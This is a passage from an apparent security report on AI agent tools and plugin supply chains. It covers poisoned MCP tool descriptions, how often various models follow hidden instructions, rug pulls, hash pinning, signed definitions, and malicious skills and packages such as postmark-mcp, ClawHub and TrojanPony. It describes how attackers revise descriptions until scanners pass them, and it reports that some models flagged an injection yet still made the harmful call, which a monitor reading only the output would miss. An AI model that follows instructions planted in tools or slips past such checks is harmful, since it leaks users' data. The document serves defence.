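A scanner designed to find hidden instructions might reasonably pass the optimised descriptions, because they promote a tool and do not tell the model to leak anything. But three detectors missed almost every explicit command, although they found every conspicuous tag, which suggests that they depend heavily on a few known markers. An attacker can run a public scanner before publishing a tool and revise the description until it passes.

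A host could also replace the supplied description with one generated from the tool's code. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a proposal to do this, called TRUSTDESC. It would remove instructions hidden in the supplied description and could reveal a mismatch between that description and what the tool does. However, it requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide. The program that writes the new description must also ignore any instructions hidden in the code's comments.

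### Disagreement over who should check

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to the maintainers of four projects, including the protocol's own software kit, and the maintainers rejected all five reports. The kit's maintainers cited the host's review of tool calls. LangChain, which maintains a framework of the same name, replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker must already control the server and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted.

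These are defensible positions for people who maintain general-purpose libraries, since a filter could corrupt legitimate descriptions and can't account for what each company permits. But they leave the check to whoever builds the agent, who may assume the library does it. Trusting a server is also a judgment about its publisher, but the model reads each new text the server supplies. Microsoft's June guidance, which advises reviewing descriptions like system prompts, is more useful to the people running agents.

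### Training models to resist

The 2026 results are good evidence that models can become much harder to mislead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the hidden instructions in 14.5% of attempts, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, followed them in 1.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. A model's own resistance works in any host and does not depend on a user reading a prompt.

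Newer models can be less safe than older ones. Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, compared with 21.6% for Mistral Large 2. An organisation can therefore lose protection without changing its rules if it changes models to save money or if its host switches between several models.

In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A monitor that only looks for such warnings in the model's output would count those cases as resisted attacks.

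Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques and used the same ones for every model. They acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks during training. The 0.4% rate for Claude Fable 5 is therefore strong evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new attacks developed against that model.

### Keeping servers apart

Invariant also proposed stricter boundaries between servers. The Model Context Protocol already limits what each server receives, so `units` cannot read the messages sent to `mail`. But the model reads the tool definitions from both, so instructions hidden in the `units` definitions can affect how it uses `mail`.

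A host could break this connection by giving each outside server its own model context. A separate model would read the definition of `convert`, perform the conversion and return only a number to the main agent. That model would have no email tool, so it couldn't act on the instruction about email. More simply, the host could enable unfamiliar servers only in sessions without access to email, private files or other sensitive tools.

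There is less evidence for separation than for the other defences. MCPTox and the 2026 framework test put the legitimate and poisoned tools in the same context, so neither measures how much separation would help. *A2M* reports that some risk remained in its experiments with information-flow controls, which limit where data from one source may go, and also when the tool definitions were reworded before the model read them.

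The boundary also has to let useful information through. In Microsoft's invoice example, the outside server cannot check a supplier's bank details unless it receives them. The host could send it only the supplier's name and account number, in fields with fixed formats, and keep the unpaid invoices out of that model's context. If the server returns free text instead of a simple match or mismatch, the text could carry instructions back to the main agent, so the host would also need to restrict the reply's format.

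## Tools that change after they are approved

In Microsoft's invoice example, the server's developer changed a tool's description after the company had approved the server. Security researchers call this kind of harmful change a rug pull.

How much protection an approval gives depends on what it refers to:

| The approval refers to | What can change while it stands |
|---|---|
| A name in a configuration | The command or address behind the name, and so the whole server |
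| A tool definition | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool |
| A package version | The other packages that it depends on |
| The code and all its dependencies | The data and outside services that the code uses |
| A remote service | Anything, because the operator controls the code |

Users may not know which components of a plugin they are approving. Red Hat's (2026) guidance on Claude Code plugins gives the example of a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server. The user approved the installation but did not approve any of these components individually.

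### MCPoison and approval by name

In 2025, Cursor asked the user to approve each server in a project's shared file the first time it appeared, and saved the answer. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported a flaw they named MCPoison: Cursor tied the answer only to the server's name. If someone later changed an approved server's command in that file, Cursor ran the new command without a prompt every time the user opened the project.

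Cursor did not compare the current command and arguments with the ones the user had approved. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, a record in a vulnerability database run by Croatia's national response team, the flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4.

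An attacker needed write access to the shared project or to files on the user's computer. The attacker could also put harmful code in the project itself, but a developer would have to run that code, whereas Cursor started the altered server as soon as the project opened.

After the fix, an approval in Cursor applies to an exact command. That is a large improvement, but the command may use a package runner to download the latest version of a server. The server's code can then change while the command stays the same, so the change would not trigger a new approval request.

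### Pinning a tool definition

A host can make the same kind of comparison for tool definitions. Pinning means fixing an approval to one exact version, which the host can identify by a hash of its content. In practice, any change to the content produces a different hash. For tool definitions, pinning works as follows:

1. When a person approves a tool, the host puts the definition into a standard form, for example by sorting its fields. The order in which the server sends them then makes no difference.
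2. The host calculates a hash of the whole definition and stores it with the server's identity and the tool's name.
3. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it calculates the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.
4. Tools with matching hashes stay available. The host holds back any new or changed tool until a person has reviewed it.
5. If the reviewer accepts the change, the host stores the new hash in place of the old one.

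Suppose an administrator has approved three tools on the `tickets` server, and the server then releases an update. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Tool | Approved hash | Hash in the new list | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | `3f9a` | `3f9a` | Keeps the tool available |
| `close` | `81c2` | `d07e` | Holds the tool for review |
| `archive` | `a61d` | None | Removes the tool |
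| `export` | None | `5b44` | Holds the new tool for review |

A held tool's definition has to stay out of the model's context, because blocking calls to `close` would not stop an attack like the one on email described earlier.

The hash also has to cover every field of the tool definition. Suppose a host hashes only the name, description and input schema, and skips approval prompts for tools marked as read-only. A server could then add that mark to a tool that deletes records. The hash would still match, and the host would run the tool without approval. Because a server may offer different tools to different accounts, the host needs a separate set of hashes for each account.

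A changed hash does not show whether the change matters. A corrected spelling mistake and a planted instruction both produce a new hash, so a reviewer needs to compare the old and new text. Ameur and colleagues found a rate of 1.6 new tools per release. At that rate, an organisation with 20 servers that each publish one release a month would have about 32 new tools to review every month, in addition to any changed ones.

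Pinning cannot detect a tool that was harmful from the start. Suppose the `convert` tool already contains the instruction to redirect email when the administrator approves it, and the host stores its hash as `c90b`. The definition in every later tool list has the same hash, so the host treats the tool as unchanged and safe to use. If the developer removes the instruction, the hash changes, and the host holds back the clean version. Someone must therefore examine the definition before the host records its hash. An organisation that adds pinning to servers already in use should also examine their tool definitions first, because some may already be harmful.

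### Plugin4Shell and the unverified commit

Plugin marketplaces can pin code as well as definitions. A marketplace's catalogue lists where the agent should fetch each plugin, often a repository managed with Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The catalogue can pin a plugin to one exact commit, a snapshot that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. Without a pin, the agent installs whatever is on the repository's default branch that day. Red Hat warns that one malicious commit to that branch would reach everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

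*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that pins did not work reliably in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Git can interpret some requests in more than one way, so whoever controlled the repository could make the agent install different code. The agent still reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but could then select other code.

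The fix takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). After fetching a plugin, the agent checks which commit is in place and stops if that commit does not match the pin.

An attacker had to control the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account, but did not need to deceive the marketplace. Even if a marketplace reviewed a plugin properly and recorded the right commit, the agent could still install something else. AIR argues that marketplaces therefore cannot close the gap. They could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the misleading names involved. But this would exclude other hosts the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

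*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an update could replace a harmless plugin with a harmful one even if the user installed nothing new.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September:

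| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, released in June, but did not mention it in the release notes |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found none in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | Google does not plan a fix because it is retiring the program for most users |

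GitHub's documentation said that later changes to the repository could not affect pinned plugins, but AIR disputes this. 三村 (2026) reported in *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避* that GitHub and the researchers disagreed about Copilot. Google still offers Gemini CLI to enterprise customers, who may therefore still have the flaw.

The evidence for the flaw is good. AIR benefits from the publicity because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, but OpenAI's changelog confirms that Codex needed the check. There is no comparable evidence of harm. AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, meaning agents that had the flaw, and 三村 found no announcement of a real attack.

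Cursor's release notes had also omitted the MCPoison fix. An administrator who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have missed both that fix and Anthropic's fix for Plugin4Shell.

### Pinned servers with changing dependencies

A server usually needs other packages to run, and these can change even if the host installs exactly the right version of the server. Developers can record the exact version and hash of each package in a lock file. If the installer ignores that file, it chooses the versions again whenever it builds the server's environment.

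Corelight, a network security company, found that one MCP server on an administrator's workstation in its lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although the server's configuration named a fixed release and nobody edited it. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed versions, including a cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

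The workstation started its servers with `uvx`, a runner for Python packages. For one community server, `uvx` ignored the project's lock file and resolved about 60 packages again at each rebuild. Most starts reused a cached build, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

The changes are more serious because of the access these servers had. In one week they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Code in any dependency would run with the same access as the server. Corelight did not report an attack through the changed packages, but FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes an attack of this kind. Cursor started a server that downloaded a malicious version of litellm, a library for calling language models, because nobody had pinned that dependency. The developer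 noticed when the computer became extremely slow.

Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at each start, installation or image build. The sample was not random, and the 23 probably differ in risk, since a server that fetches packages at every start changes more often than one that fetches them only at installation. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, informed the servers' maintainers or distributors. One vendor is repackaging its server, and a company that runs an agent marketplace now checks submissions for the problem.

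Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing them once from lock files with hashes, starting them directly instead of through the runner, and turning off their update checks. The assistants started the servers 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages always matched the original list.

However, frozen packages do not receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the runner would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann recommends following each maintainer's advice on updates, and every night he checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities. An organisation without that capacity could reasonably update the lock file on a regular schedule and wait a few days before adopting a new release, unless it fixes an urgent flaw. Hijacked releases are sometimes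 available for only minutes or hours, so a short delay would avoid many of them.

### Reviewed snapshots and live lists

Pinning also delays useful changes, and two large products have handled that delay differently. ChatGPT keeps a reviewed snapshot of the tools in each app (an outside service that the assistant can call), so changes to the tool list on the developer's server do not reach users until the snapshot changes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also used lists fixed at publication until mid-2026. Microsoft then switched to lists that Copilot gets from the server at run time, and added screening of the tools at that stage.

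The argument for a live list is the one Microsoft made for Copilot Studio, that it reduces maintenance and errors. The argument for a snapshot is that the model sees only definitions that have been through a review. Their effects differ according to what changes on the server:

| Change on the server | With a reviewed snapshot | With a live list |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a useful tool | Users wait for the next snapshot | Users can have it immediately |
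| The developer renames a required argument | Calls may fail until the snapshot changes | The model uses the new name |
| The developer corrects a misleading description | The model keeps reading the old one | The model reads the new one |
| An attacker adds an instruction to a description | The model does not see it before a review | The model sees it unless screening catches it |
| An attacker changes the code but not the definition | The change takes effect immediately | The change takes effect immediately |

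Screening at run time is a weaker check than comparison with a snapshot, which detects any difference. Like the scanners described earlier, the screening software has to recognise that a text is harmful. But it can examine every new version within moments, while a human review may take long enough that a developer puts off a needed correction.

A snapshot also makes it easier to keep a policy complete. The set of tools changes only when the snapshot does, so an administrator who receives notice can write rules before new tools arrive. With a live list, tools that no rule covers can appear between requests. However, a vendor's review does not replace the customer's own decision. A vendor can confirm that a new export tool does what its description says and still not know whether a particular company wants its agents to export customer records.

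Hosts can handle different kinds of changes differently. A host could remove withdrawn tools immediately, since continuing to offer them only causes errors, and hold new or changed definitions for review. In that review, it could prioritize changes that add an argument or extend what the tool can do. The individual switches in Copilot Studio hold back new tools but not changed ones.

### Signed definitions

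With a hash alone, a host can detect that a definition has changed but cannot tell who changed it. A digital signature adds that information. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed an extension to the Model Context Protocol that uses signed tool definitions, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). Each definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and a publisher may not alter a version after releasing it. When a user approves a tool, the host stores the approved version. When the host later lists the tool, it checks the signature again and asks the user for a new approval if the version or permissions have changed. The proposal often relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access to online services, to establish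 identities and permissions.

ETDI would help with impersonation as well as rug pulls. Suppose an attacker registers a server that copies the name and description of a bank's payment tool. A host that only pinned the definition at first approval would record the copy as good. A host using ETDI could reject the copy before anyone approved it, because the attacker could not produce the bank's signature. But the host would need a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the bank. If it accepted any valid signature, the attacker could sign the copy with another key.

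A valid signature does not make a definition safe. A dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned description, and so can someone who has stolen an honest publisher's key. If the user approves the first version without noticing the malicious instruction, ETDI preserves that instruction just as a hash would. New versions also trigger new prompts, which can cause fatigue, as in any approval system.

The choice of fields matters for signatures too. Molecule AI, a small vendor of agent software, plans to have plugin authors sign each tool's name, description and input schema. If authors sign only those fields, someone who controls the plugin's files could still change an annotation without invalidating the signature.

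### What a remote server does with a call

Hashes and signatures apply to fixed data, such as a definition or a package. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the host receives only the definitions and results that the server sends. The operator can change the server's program between calls without changing any definition.

Consider an outside server with a tool called `check_account`, which compares a supplier's name with a bank account number and returns "match" or "no match". Its definition has a valid signature, and the hash is the same every day. One night the operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems, changes the program so that it also keeps a copy of every account number. The next morning the host repeats its checks:

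| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the server at the approved address? | Yes |
| Is the publisher's signature valid? | Yes |
| Does the definition match the approved hash? | Yes |
| Does the tool return a correct answer? | Yes |
| Does the operator keep the account numbers? | The host cannot tell |

The program could also behave well during a review and differently afterwards, or treat one customer differently from the rest. Testing it more often would reveal some changes in its answers, but not what the operator does with the data.

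Running the server locally helps if the operator publishes the code, because the organisation can then freeze the program and its dependencies, as Corelight did. But many local servers mainly pass requests to a remote service, whose operator can still change how it handles them.

Another possibility is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces signed evidence of the program it is running. A host could compare that evidence with a reviewed version of the program. This would make checking a remote server more like checking a pinned package, but the server's operator would have to support attestation and publish enough for others to review the program. Any other service the program contacts would need its own check.

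Monitoring can catch some of the remaining changes. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises looking for sudden changes in an agent's behaviour, unexpected schema changes and calls to unknown domains. An organisation can see such calls when they come from its own machines. But if the operator of `check_account` copies the numbers to another database inside the operator's own systems, the customer's network records look the same as before.

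The separation between servers described earlier is a more dependable protection because it limits what a remote server receives. The operator of `check_account` could still keep the account numbers that the host sends, but would not receive the company's invoices.

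## Malicious and hijacked packages in tool marketplaces

Pinning and signatures protect an organisation only if the version it approved was safe, and that version usually comes from a public registry or marketplace. A weather server might reach an agent in four steps:

1. The author keeps the code in a source repository, often on GitHub.
2. The author publishes a packaged copy to a registry such as npm, for JavaScript, or PyPI, for Python.
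3. An MCP registry lists the server and points to the package.
4. A user or an agent picks the server from the list, and the host downloads the package and runs it.

Skills often go through fewer steps to reach an agent. A marketplace such as ClawHub or skills.sh lists the skill, and the files may come directly from the author's repository.

| Step | Usual check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
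| Source repository | The account has permission to change the code | Whether the change is harmful |
| Package registry | The account has permission to publish under this name | Whether the package matches the source repository |
| MCP registry | The publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name | What the package's code does |
| Skill marketplace | Automated scanners found nothing, in marketplaces that use them | Whether the files change after the scan |
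| Host | The user approved the installation, and any allowlist permits it | Whether anyone has read the contents |

Most of these checks establish who may publish something, not whether it is safe. The official MCP registry stores only descriptions of servers and links to their packages, but a user who sees a server in a registry may assume that someone examined its code.

### How attackers have used package registries

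npm and PyPI also began with few restrictions. According to Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, malicious packages eventually forced such registries to adopt stronger signing and to verify publishers. The attacks that led to these changes can also affect agents, because many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages.

In the simplest attack, the attacker publishes a package with a name close to that of a popular one and waits for someone to mistype or misremember the popular name.

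In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan described an attack that works even when the package name is typed correctly. If a company keeps a package called `acme-billing` in a private registry at version 1.4, an attacker can publish a package with the same name on npm at version 99.0. An installer that searches both registries and picks the higher version will install the attacker's copy. Birsan's harmless test packages ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. A company that starts an internal MCP server by its package name could be attacked the same way.

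Attackers also take over the accounts of real maintainers. The security company Sophos described a case at Packagist, the main registry for PHP packages. Someone obtained the passwords to four inactive accounts, copied the 14 GitHub projects linked to them, and pointed the registry's entries at the copies. The intruder published no harmful code. SkillShield reported that attackers hijacked two releases of the LiteLLM library in March 2026 to steal login keys and cloud credentials.

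The Shai-Hulud malware of September 2025 automated this kind of takeover. When a developer installed an infected npm package, the malware searched the computer for credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing to npm, it released infected versions of the developer's own packages. It infected more than 500 packages.

Language models are another source of wrong names, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a model to suggest it again. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes than the older ones in that study. But an agent that can install packages by itself may act on an invented name before a person sees it.

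### What each remedy stops

Besides the lockfiles and waiting periods described in the previous section, registries and developers use three other remedies:

- A **reserved namespace** is a prefix, such as `@acme/`, under which only its owner can publish.
- With **trusted publishing**, the registry accepts a release from a particular automated build and gives that build a credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer has to store a permanent one.
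- A **provenance record** is a signed statement of which source code and which build produced a package.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved namespace | Someone else publishing under the owner's prefix, including by dependency confusion | Lookalike prefixes, and names without a prefix |
| Lockfile | Unnoticed changes between one installation and the next | A release that was already harmful when the developer recorded it |
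| Trusted publishing | Theft of a permanent publishing credential | A dishonest maintainer, or an attacker who can change the source code or the build |
| Provenance record | Passing off altered code as the product of the original repository, if the installer checks the record | Harmful code in the repository itself |
| Waiting period | Harmful releases that someone discovers during the wait | Harm that stays hidden for longer, and urgent fixes that arrive late |

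Trusted publishing would have made it harder for Shai-Hulud to spread, but only where maintainers had also revoked their old credentials. A waiting period is the only one of these remedies that protects against a maintainer who decides to add harmful code, and it has to last long enough for someone to notice.

### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service for sending email, maintained a server in a GitHub repository called `postmark-mcp`. An unrelated developer copied its code and published it on npm under the same name. Early versions worked as expected. From version 1.0.16, the server secretly sent a copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

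Koi discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged unusual behaviour in the new release and its researchers read the code. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that users had already installed continued to send the emails. A public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September.

Rules in the host would probably not have caught this. The package added only one line of code, so the tool's definition and its hash stayed the same. A rule on recipients would have checked the address in the model's request, which was correct. The server added the second address after the host had checked the call.

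Koi estimated the damage from npm's figure of 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 20% of these were in active use, which it took to mean 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 300 × 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Both results are guesses, as Koi acknowledged. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. One organisation can download a package many times, so the estimate of 300 organisations may well be too high.

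The accounts also differ on how users came to trust the package. Koi describes a tool that had worked for months and become part of developers' routines. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first release to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that is right, the 15 clean versions appeared within two days, and users more likely trusted Postmark's name than the package's track record.

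The dates also allow a rough test of waiting periods. The malicious version appeared on 17 September and the public record nine days later. A host that waited seven days would have accepted the release on 24 September, before the record existed, but a 14-day wait would have kept it out. A lockfile would have protected people who already had a clean version, but not anyone who first installed the server that week. Trusted publishing would have made no difference, because the attacker was the package's legitimate publisher on npm. A host could have rejected the package by requiring a provenance record that pointed to Postmark's repository, but someone would have had to specify that repository in advance.

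### ClawHub

ClawHub is a community marketplace of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov examined it with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and Koi found that 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious. Underhill (2026) reported on 3 February, in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, that all but six of these appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Some of the new malicious skills posed as tools that scan other skills for security problems.

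These skill counts do not show how many people installed the skills, but an installation could do a lot of damage. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent's own authority. A malicious skill could therefore act through any account the agent was logged in to.

Trend Micro found skills on ClawHub that installed a program for stealing data from Macs. After ClawHub took them down, the code was still in the marketplace's GitHub repository and on other sites, including skills.sh. An organisation that blocks a skill by its ClawHub listing would miss those copies. Blocking it by a hash of its files would catch every identical copy, but not one that an attacker had altered slightly.

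### Skills whose repositories changed hands

A marketplace that only links to a repository depends on the repository's owner staying the same. When a GitHub user changes their account name, the old name can become available to others. An attacker can claim it and create a repository with the same name as the original. The marketplace's link then leads to the attacker's files, even though nobody has edited the listing.

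CraftedSignal (2026) summarises a study that found 121 skills open to this kind of takeover. They relied on just seven repositories, and the most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads. The finding doesn't mean that anyone had taken the skills over.

GitHub blocks some takeovers by permanently retiring the names of heavily used repositories. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) says that repositories below a usage threshold remain exposed, because retiring every old name would inconvenience users with a good reason to reuse one. This compromise is reasonable for ordinary projects, but a repository with little traffic can still supply a skill that a marketplace promotes, so the marketplace needs its own protection. It could pin each skill to the commit it reviewed, although this works reliably only in agents without the Plugin4Shell flaw.

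In September 2026, AIR reported that 925 skills had been hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The announcement gives no method for either count. It also leaves unclear whether criminals took over the repositories or AIR's own researchers did so as a demonstration. A demonstration is plausible because AIR had earlier tested a popular marketplace by placing a harmless skill there, which reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about that figure, which comes from AIR alone.

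### Copies of popular skills

Other attackers copy popular skills. On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, in which attackers had published "improved" versions of well-known coding skills since July. Zahn explains in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals but also installed a program that steals passwords. One was still listed on skills.sh three days after AIR's report, with passing results from three security scanners.

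AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 413 of them were forks, copies that GitHub users make of a repository. These forks stayed online after the attacker's account was gone. Another 20 belonged to a real developer whose GitHub credential the attacker had stolen, and one had 3,300 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Advice to install skills only from the original author is sound, but it would not protect someone who downloaded from one of these 20.

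TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that Zenity Labs, a security research group, had found attackers making harmless copies of skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads. That total doesn't show how many people received a malicious version, since some may have installed the skill before the change and never updated it.

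The published figures for these incidents measure different things:

| Incident | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 1,643 downloads | Total downloads, including repeated ones |
| postmark-mcp | 300 organisations | Koi's guess |
| ClawHub | 824 malicious skills | Koi's count of skills, not of victims |
| Hijacked skills | 925 skills and 134,000 agents | AIR's figures, without a published method in its September announcement |
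| TrojanPony | 487 repositories | AIR's count of places to download the malware, not of infected computers |
| Zenity's largest family | 1.7 million downloads | Total downloads, not infections |

### Why measured rates differ so much

Several groups have scanned whole marketplaces, with results ranging from under 1% to over 40%. SkillSafe, which sells skill security tools, summarises an audit by the security company Snyk. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's early analysis of OpenClaw skills. The largest study, summarised by CraftedSignal, compared several scanners on the same collection.

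| Measurement | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, early 2026 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Malicious skills | About 17% |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills | About 7.7% |
| Snyk, 2026 | 3,984 skills | Skills with a security flaw | 36% |
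| Snyk, 2026 | The same skills | Active malware | 1.9% |
| Study in CraftedSignal, 2026 | 238,180 skills from several marketplaces | Skills that a scanner flagged | 3.79% to 41.93%, depending on the scanner |

The figures differ partly because a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. A skill that stores a password carelessly has a flaw, but its author may have meant no harm. Hartmann, in *Agent Skills*, cites research that found vulnerabilities in more than a quarter of public skills, which is close to Snyk's 36% and far from its 1.9%. Both types matter to an organisation, which would fix vulnerable skills and remove malicious ones.

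A single attacker can also determine the rate. Without the one large campaign, Koi's first count would have been 6 skills out of 2,857, or 0.2%. The 11.9% rate was accurate for ClawHub that week but is weak evidence about other marketplaces, or about ClawHub a month later.

Detection methods account for much of the rest. In the largest study, the strictest scanner flagged about 100,000 skills and the most lenient about 9,000, from the same collection. After the researchers compared the flagged skills with the repositories they came from, only 0.52% of the collection, about 1,240 skills, remained under suspicion. The comparison probably removed many false alarms, because surrounding code can explain a command that looks dangerous by itself. It could also clear a harmful skill in a respectable repository, such as those that TrojanPony took over.

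A much smaller scan illustrates the false alarms. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, a company that runs a fleet of agents. They read all 276 of its high or critical findings:

| Result of reading the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 |
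| Accurate, but not malicious | 7 |
| False alarm | 269 (97.5%) |

Some of the false alarms were skills that quoted an injected instruction to warn the agent against it. The scanner blocked 9 of 10 planted harmful skills, so it was useful for catching problems before installation, but none of the ten had been designed to evade it. Zahn reports that in June 2026, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits needed less than an hour in most cases to get around the scanners then used by skills.sh.

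There are fewer measurements of MCP servers. Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 open-source servers for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025) and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Both figures come from automated tools, so they are closer to the scanner results above than to a count of confirmed attacks.

None of these rates measures a user's chance of installing something harmful, because a marketplace could contain many malicious skills that nobody downloads, or a single one that thousands of people use.

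### Where the comparison with packages breaks down

A harmful package has to contain or fetch harmful code, but a skill may contain only written instructions, which the agent carries out with tools it already has. Suppose a company installs a skill for preparing expense reports, and one line directs the agent to send a copy of each report to an outside accountant. That line is useful if the company employs the accountant, but otherwise it leaks financial data. Scanning the skill can't distinguish the two cases because the text is the same in both.

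*SkillSafetyBench* (Xu, 2026) tests whether agents act unsafely when the user's request is harmless but there is a harmful influence in the skill's guidance, in local files or in the environment where the agent runs commands. Each of the 155 cases, which span 47 tasks, has its own check for unsafe actions. The attacks repeatedly led agents to act unsafely, and the pattern of failures varied with the combination of model and agent software. A marketplace that tests a skill with one agent therefore can't assume that the skill will be safe with another.

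Written instructions also affect coverage differently. A malicious server usually adds its own tools, which an administrator can find by comparing the list of tools with the list of rules. The expense skill adds no tools and uses the email tool that the administrator has already allowed, so coverage stays at 100%.

Some remedies for packages, including hashes, work equally well for text. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) recorded a hash for each of 60 skills, plugins and local server packages and compared them every day. In a test with planted changes, the comparison caught a line added to a skill's instructions that their existing scan of configuration files had missed. Reserved namespaces also work for text, since a lookalike name works the same way whatever the files contain.

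Provenance is less useful. It can show that the expense skill came from a particular author's repository, but that author may have written the harmful line. Code scanning has nothing to examine in a skill without code, and scanners that read the text must judge lines whose harm depends on context.

Alfred and Bob also wait 14 days before trusting a changed skill again, unless someone gives a written reason for an exception. The wait should work well against malware like TrojanPony's, which security companies can recognise on any infected computer, but it is probably weaker against harmful instructions. An agent that sends reports to the wrong accountant leaves no malicious file to find, so two weeks may pass without a warning.

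A skill can also tell the agent to read further instructions from a web page. The page's owner can then change what the agent does without changing the skill's files or hash. The Hacker News therefore recommends examining whatever a skill points to as well as its files, but that review goes out of date as soon as the page changes. A marketplace could instead require authors to include all instructions in the skill itself, where a hash would cover them. A host could also treat any page the agent fetches as untrusted data, even when an approved skill directed it there.

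## What browser extensions show about third-party permissions

Web browsers have let users install software from outside developers for much longer than AI agents have. A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature, such as blocking ads. Like an agent's tools, it can access the user's accounts and data. Browser makers have tried several remedies that people now propose for agents, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

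### How Chrome controls an extension

Every extension for Google's Chrome contains a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension needs to access. This is a simplified manifest for an invented extension that saves recipes:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.4",
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"]
}
```

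The `storage` permission lets the extension keep data in the browser. `<all_urls>` gives it access to every website, since a recipe could be on any of them. If the extension tries to read the user's bookmarks, Chrome blocks the attempt because the manifest does not list that permission. Chrome can enforce this because the extension runs inside the browser and can reach protected data only through functions that Chrome provides.

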